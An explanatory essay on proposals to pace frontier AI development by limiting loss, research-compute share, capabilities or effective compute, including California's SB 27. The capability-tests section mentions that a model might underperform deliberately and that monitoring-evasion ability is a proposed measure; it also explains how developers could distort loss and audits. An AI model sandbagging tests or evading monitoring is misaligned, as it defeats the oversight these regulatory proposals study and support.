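Inspectors can estimate how many operations a training run used from the number of chips and how long they ran, but developers can train a stronger model with the same number of operations every year. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 therefore limit a different quantity. Their supporters want to "pace" AI development by controlling how soon companies reach a given level of capability. In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

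The proposals would limit how well a model predicts text, how much of a company's computation goes into research, or what a system can do. A quantity that replaces a count of operations in a treaty should be known before training, easy for outsiders to check and hard for developers to distort.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. For each token in a sample, the software records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, which is another name for the pre-training loss. Perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, then

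loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4 ≈ 0.805

perplexity = e^0.805 ≈ 2.24

The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No model can reach that on real text, and nobody knows how close one can get.

Small differences in perplexity can correspond to very large differences in ability. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own test sample, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.69 for GPT-3.5 to 2.14 for the model that did new mathematics.

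On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

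Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. Better training methods lower a model's loss, so a limit on loss can cover an efficient model that stays below a compute threshold, as most of the 2026 Claude models did. A limit on loss also doesn't have to be adjusted as methods improve, as a compute threshold does, at least for gains in pre-training.

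Kaplan also sees drawbacks to limiting loss: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily manipulate it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure. A limit near that level would not have prevented most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

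The third drawback matters because Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Mowshowitz agrees and expects it to make models less aligned with what people want. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Capabilities might jump once the limit was lifted.

### How a developer could distort its loss

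In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give very low probabilities to ordinary words like "size", which would raise its measured loss without making it much less useful.

Even a small distortion of this kind has a large effect. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer makes it give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the sample. Each of those tokens adds 13.8 to the sum, so the new loss is

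0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

On paper, a model that can do new mathematics would now look only slightly better than GPT-4. Inspectors could detect the distortion by looking at individual tokens, but a developer could spread it more evenly across them.

Loss also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 1,000, a company that splits it into 1,250 tokens reports a loss of 0.80, and one that splits it into 1,000 longer tokens reports 1.00, though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy, but the companies would still need a common sample. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall, as oaoage explains.

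*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, so even an honest measurement can rank two models wrongly. Suppose one model predicts nine tokens out of ten correctly with 99% confidence, but gives the correct tenth token a probability of one in 10,000. Its loss is 0.93. Another model predicts only eight correctly, with 70% confidence, and gives the correct token a probability of 30% in the other two cases. Its loss is lower, at 0.53, because confident mistakes raise the loss so much.

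Developers can't know a model's loss for certain before training, but they can forecast it from smaller runs if their methods stay the same. They can also measure it throughout the run and stop at the limit, which is an advantage over tests that make sense only on a finished model. To check the loss, an inspector would need access to the unfinished model and text that the developer had never seen. MIRI's draft agreement could accommodate this because it already lets inspectors request checkpoints during declared runs. Inspectors can't infer loss from satellite images or electricity bills, so a loss limit would not help them judge what an undeclared site was training.

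### The share of computation spent on research

Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used and how long it ran. It would use both AI and human judgement to classify each job as capabilities work or something else, such as serving customers, checking for misuse, or safety research. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computation without a limit and 20% with one.

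This limit applies before anyone trains a large model. Unlike the EU's count of training compute, it also covers the experiments companies run to find better methods and data. It could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that weakens fixed compute thresholds.

However, a cap on a share of computation lets the biggest companies do the most research. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million H100s running at 40% utilisation could spend 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year on research, enough for 25 training runs of 10^26. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, its research would return to its level before the cap after about 21 months. A treaty meant to hold research steady would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or cap the absolute amount.

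Checking a share is also harder than checking a total, because auditors have to know the purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that the boundary has many edge cases. They worry most about companies that misclassify research or move it to computers outside the audited system. As a partial check, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. They hope thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 percentage points, but a company under a 20% cap might then still be using 26%, almost a third more than the rules allow.

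The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, had suggested a way to avoid the classification problem in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a company to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computation on outside customers and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety work, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to make its models more capable would be giving its discoveries to competitors.

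They also propose that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. An auditor could check a model's age by comparing its file with a digital fingerprint recorded when training ended, without testing what the model could do. It would be harder to show that researchers had not secretly used a newer model.

They would prefer to limit risk directly, once auditors are capable of running such a regime. For example, a company might be allowed to cause at most a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe each month. That adds up to about 11% a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002% that Barten suggested for loss of control. Auditors can't yet measure either level of risk, and governments would probably find it hard to agree on a limit, since these examples differ so much.

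In a partial step towards disclosure, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computation and says it will give outside evaluators access to verify such figures. Regulators would need figures like these before they could choose a cap, although publishing them does not itself limit how a company uses its computation.

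### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, which would write a research cap into law. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

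From April 2027, these developers could use only a certain percentage of their computation for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the delay blank. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and from July 2027 it could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways.

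The compute threshold mainly determines which developers the law covers. A developer just above it would face the same percentage cap as one a hundred times above it. But the threshold also defines the "frontier models" that the delay applies to, and Lifland and colleagues consider this the bill's main weakness. A company could do its AI research with new models trained below 10^25, which the delay doesn't cover.

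With a nine-month delay and methods that improve by a factor of g each year, a new model at the threshold would match an older one trained with

10^25 × g^0.75 operations

That is 3.3 × 10^25 at a fivefold annual improvement, and between 8 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 at MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold. At the faster rates, a company could therefore train a new, exempt model to replace many of the older models that the law would let it use. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The $1 billion test has the same problem. It counts only research on models above 10^25, so a company might avoid the law altogether by moving enough research to smaller models.

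The bill measures research in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 B200s to serve customers. If it counts operations at 16-bit speed, a B200 equals about 2.2 H100s, and research makes up 31% of the total. If it counts at the fastest speed each chip offers, a B200 equals about five H100s, and research makes up 17%. Under a 20% cap, the same research would be illegal by the first method and legal by the second. A common conversion table would remove this choice.

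Independent verification of the companies' monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and the state would have no power to audit them until then. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the sponsors of SB 27, still support the bill. They hope, "quite optimistically", that it could gain about a year. Mowshowitz also supports it, because he thinks AI may be improving itself within a year, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. An OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about capping a share of computation.

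Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has proposed a simpler rule than the delay that would require a company to release a model publicly before using it for its own research. Mowshowitz fears this would create perverse incentives. For instance, a company might release a dangerous model early so that its researchers could start using it.

### Capability tests and adjusted compute

Lawmakers could also limit capabilities directly. Capability tests track risk more closely than training compute does, but their results come later. Heim and Koessler also argue against using them as a first filter because evaluators find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, developers can choose the tests that suit them, and a model might underperform deliberately. Publishing detailed results might also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals and intensify the race between them.

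Kaplan thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, would be harder to manipulate than loss, though developers could still do it. Lifland and colleagues would add tests that developers haven't seen, and would use the index to adjust the limits they propose on research compute. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. All of these can be measured only after a model exists, and forecasts of a future model's abilities are still unreliable.

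Effective compute is an attempt to keep the advantages of counting operations while allowing for better methods. It is the number of operations a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier date:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since that date

A limit on effective compute works like a compute threshold that falls automatically as methods improve, but the improvement is hard to measure. If methods improve 1.9-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han found in small models, a run of 10^25 operations two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 3.6 × 10^25. If they improve fivefold a year, the same run has an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^26. Under a limit of 10^26, the model would be legal only by the first estimate.

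Heim and Koessler note that researchers haven't agreed on which performance measure to use for effective compute or when to apply it. Effective compute based on capability tests has all the weaknesses of those tests. Heim and Koessler think a version based on loss tracks risk only as well as plain training compute does. That view was easier to believe in 2024, and Kaplan's preference for loss is more convincing now that outsiders know how capable efficient methods can make a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

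A developer would also know a model's full effective compute only after training it, which is too late for a ban that is supposed to stop the run. The developer can estimate the gain from a new method in small trial runs, but some methods help much more in large ones.

### Bans defined by traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would prohibit AI systems based on their traits, including some that it treats as precursors of superintelligence. Miotti's 2023 draft and ControlAI's proposals also contain bans of this kind. Because these bans don't depend on the number of training operations, they can cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and they don't cover a harmless model just because it is large.

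A developer may not know in advance whether a system will have a forbidden trait, and an inspector can't tell from the chips. The developer also has an incentive to interpret borderline results in its own favour. A law can deal with an obvious violation, such as a company announcing that it has built a system designed to improve itself without human involvement, but it would be much harder to enforce against a company that says its system only assists its researchers.

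The EU's AI Act and MIRI's draft address this by combining a trait with a compute threshold. Both treat crossing the threshold as presumptive evidence that a system has the trait, or that someone is trying to build one that does. Officials can then use the operation count to regulate the trait lawmakers care about.

### Who is covered and what is limited

In several other proposals, the operation count decides who is covered, while a different quantity determines what they may do.

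| Proposal | Who is covered | What decides what they may do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 | Developers with a model above 10^25 and $1 billion of research spending | Share of computation spent on research, and age of the models used for it |
| Heim and Koessler | Developers above a compute threshold | Capability tests and risk assessments |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Models above a compute threshold set by the safety institutes | The institutes' judgement of risk |
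| OpenAI's proposal | Companies that agree to take part | Perplexity and other measurements |

OpenAI's proposal does not need an operation count because companies would join voluntarily. Under a law or treaty, regulators must identify developers who would rather not take part before they can request logs or test results from them. Training compute is useful for this because a rough estimate is enough. A twofold error matters little when deciding whether to examine a large company, but it could determine whether a training run is legal under a strict cap.

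Some defenders of compute thresholds argue that only a limit on operations can be enforced before a dangerous system exists. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, but the stronger claim is persuasive for a treaty between rivals. If the treaty bans training runs above a certain size, inspectors who discover 800 undeclared H100s need only calculate that the site could perform 10^25 operations in a year. They don't have to predict the loss or abilities of the model its owner plans to train, which they couldn't calculate.

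The argument is less convincing for declared sites. A limit on research compute also applies before a system exists, and inspectors can stop a run when its loss reaches a limit. Counting training operations accurately now requires inside information too. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning post-training, which outsiders can't measure from a model's size and data alone. Inspectors with enough access to count those operations could also measure the model's loss and read the company's research logs. At an undeclared site, inspectors may know only the number of chips and how long the chips could have run.
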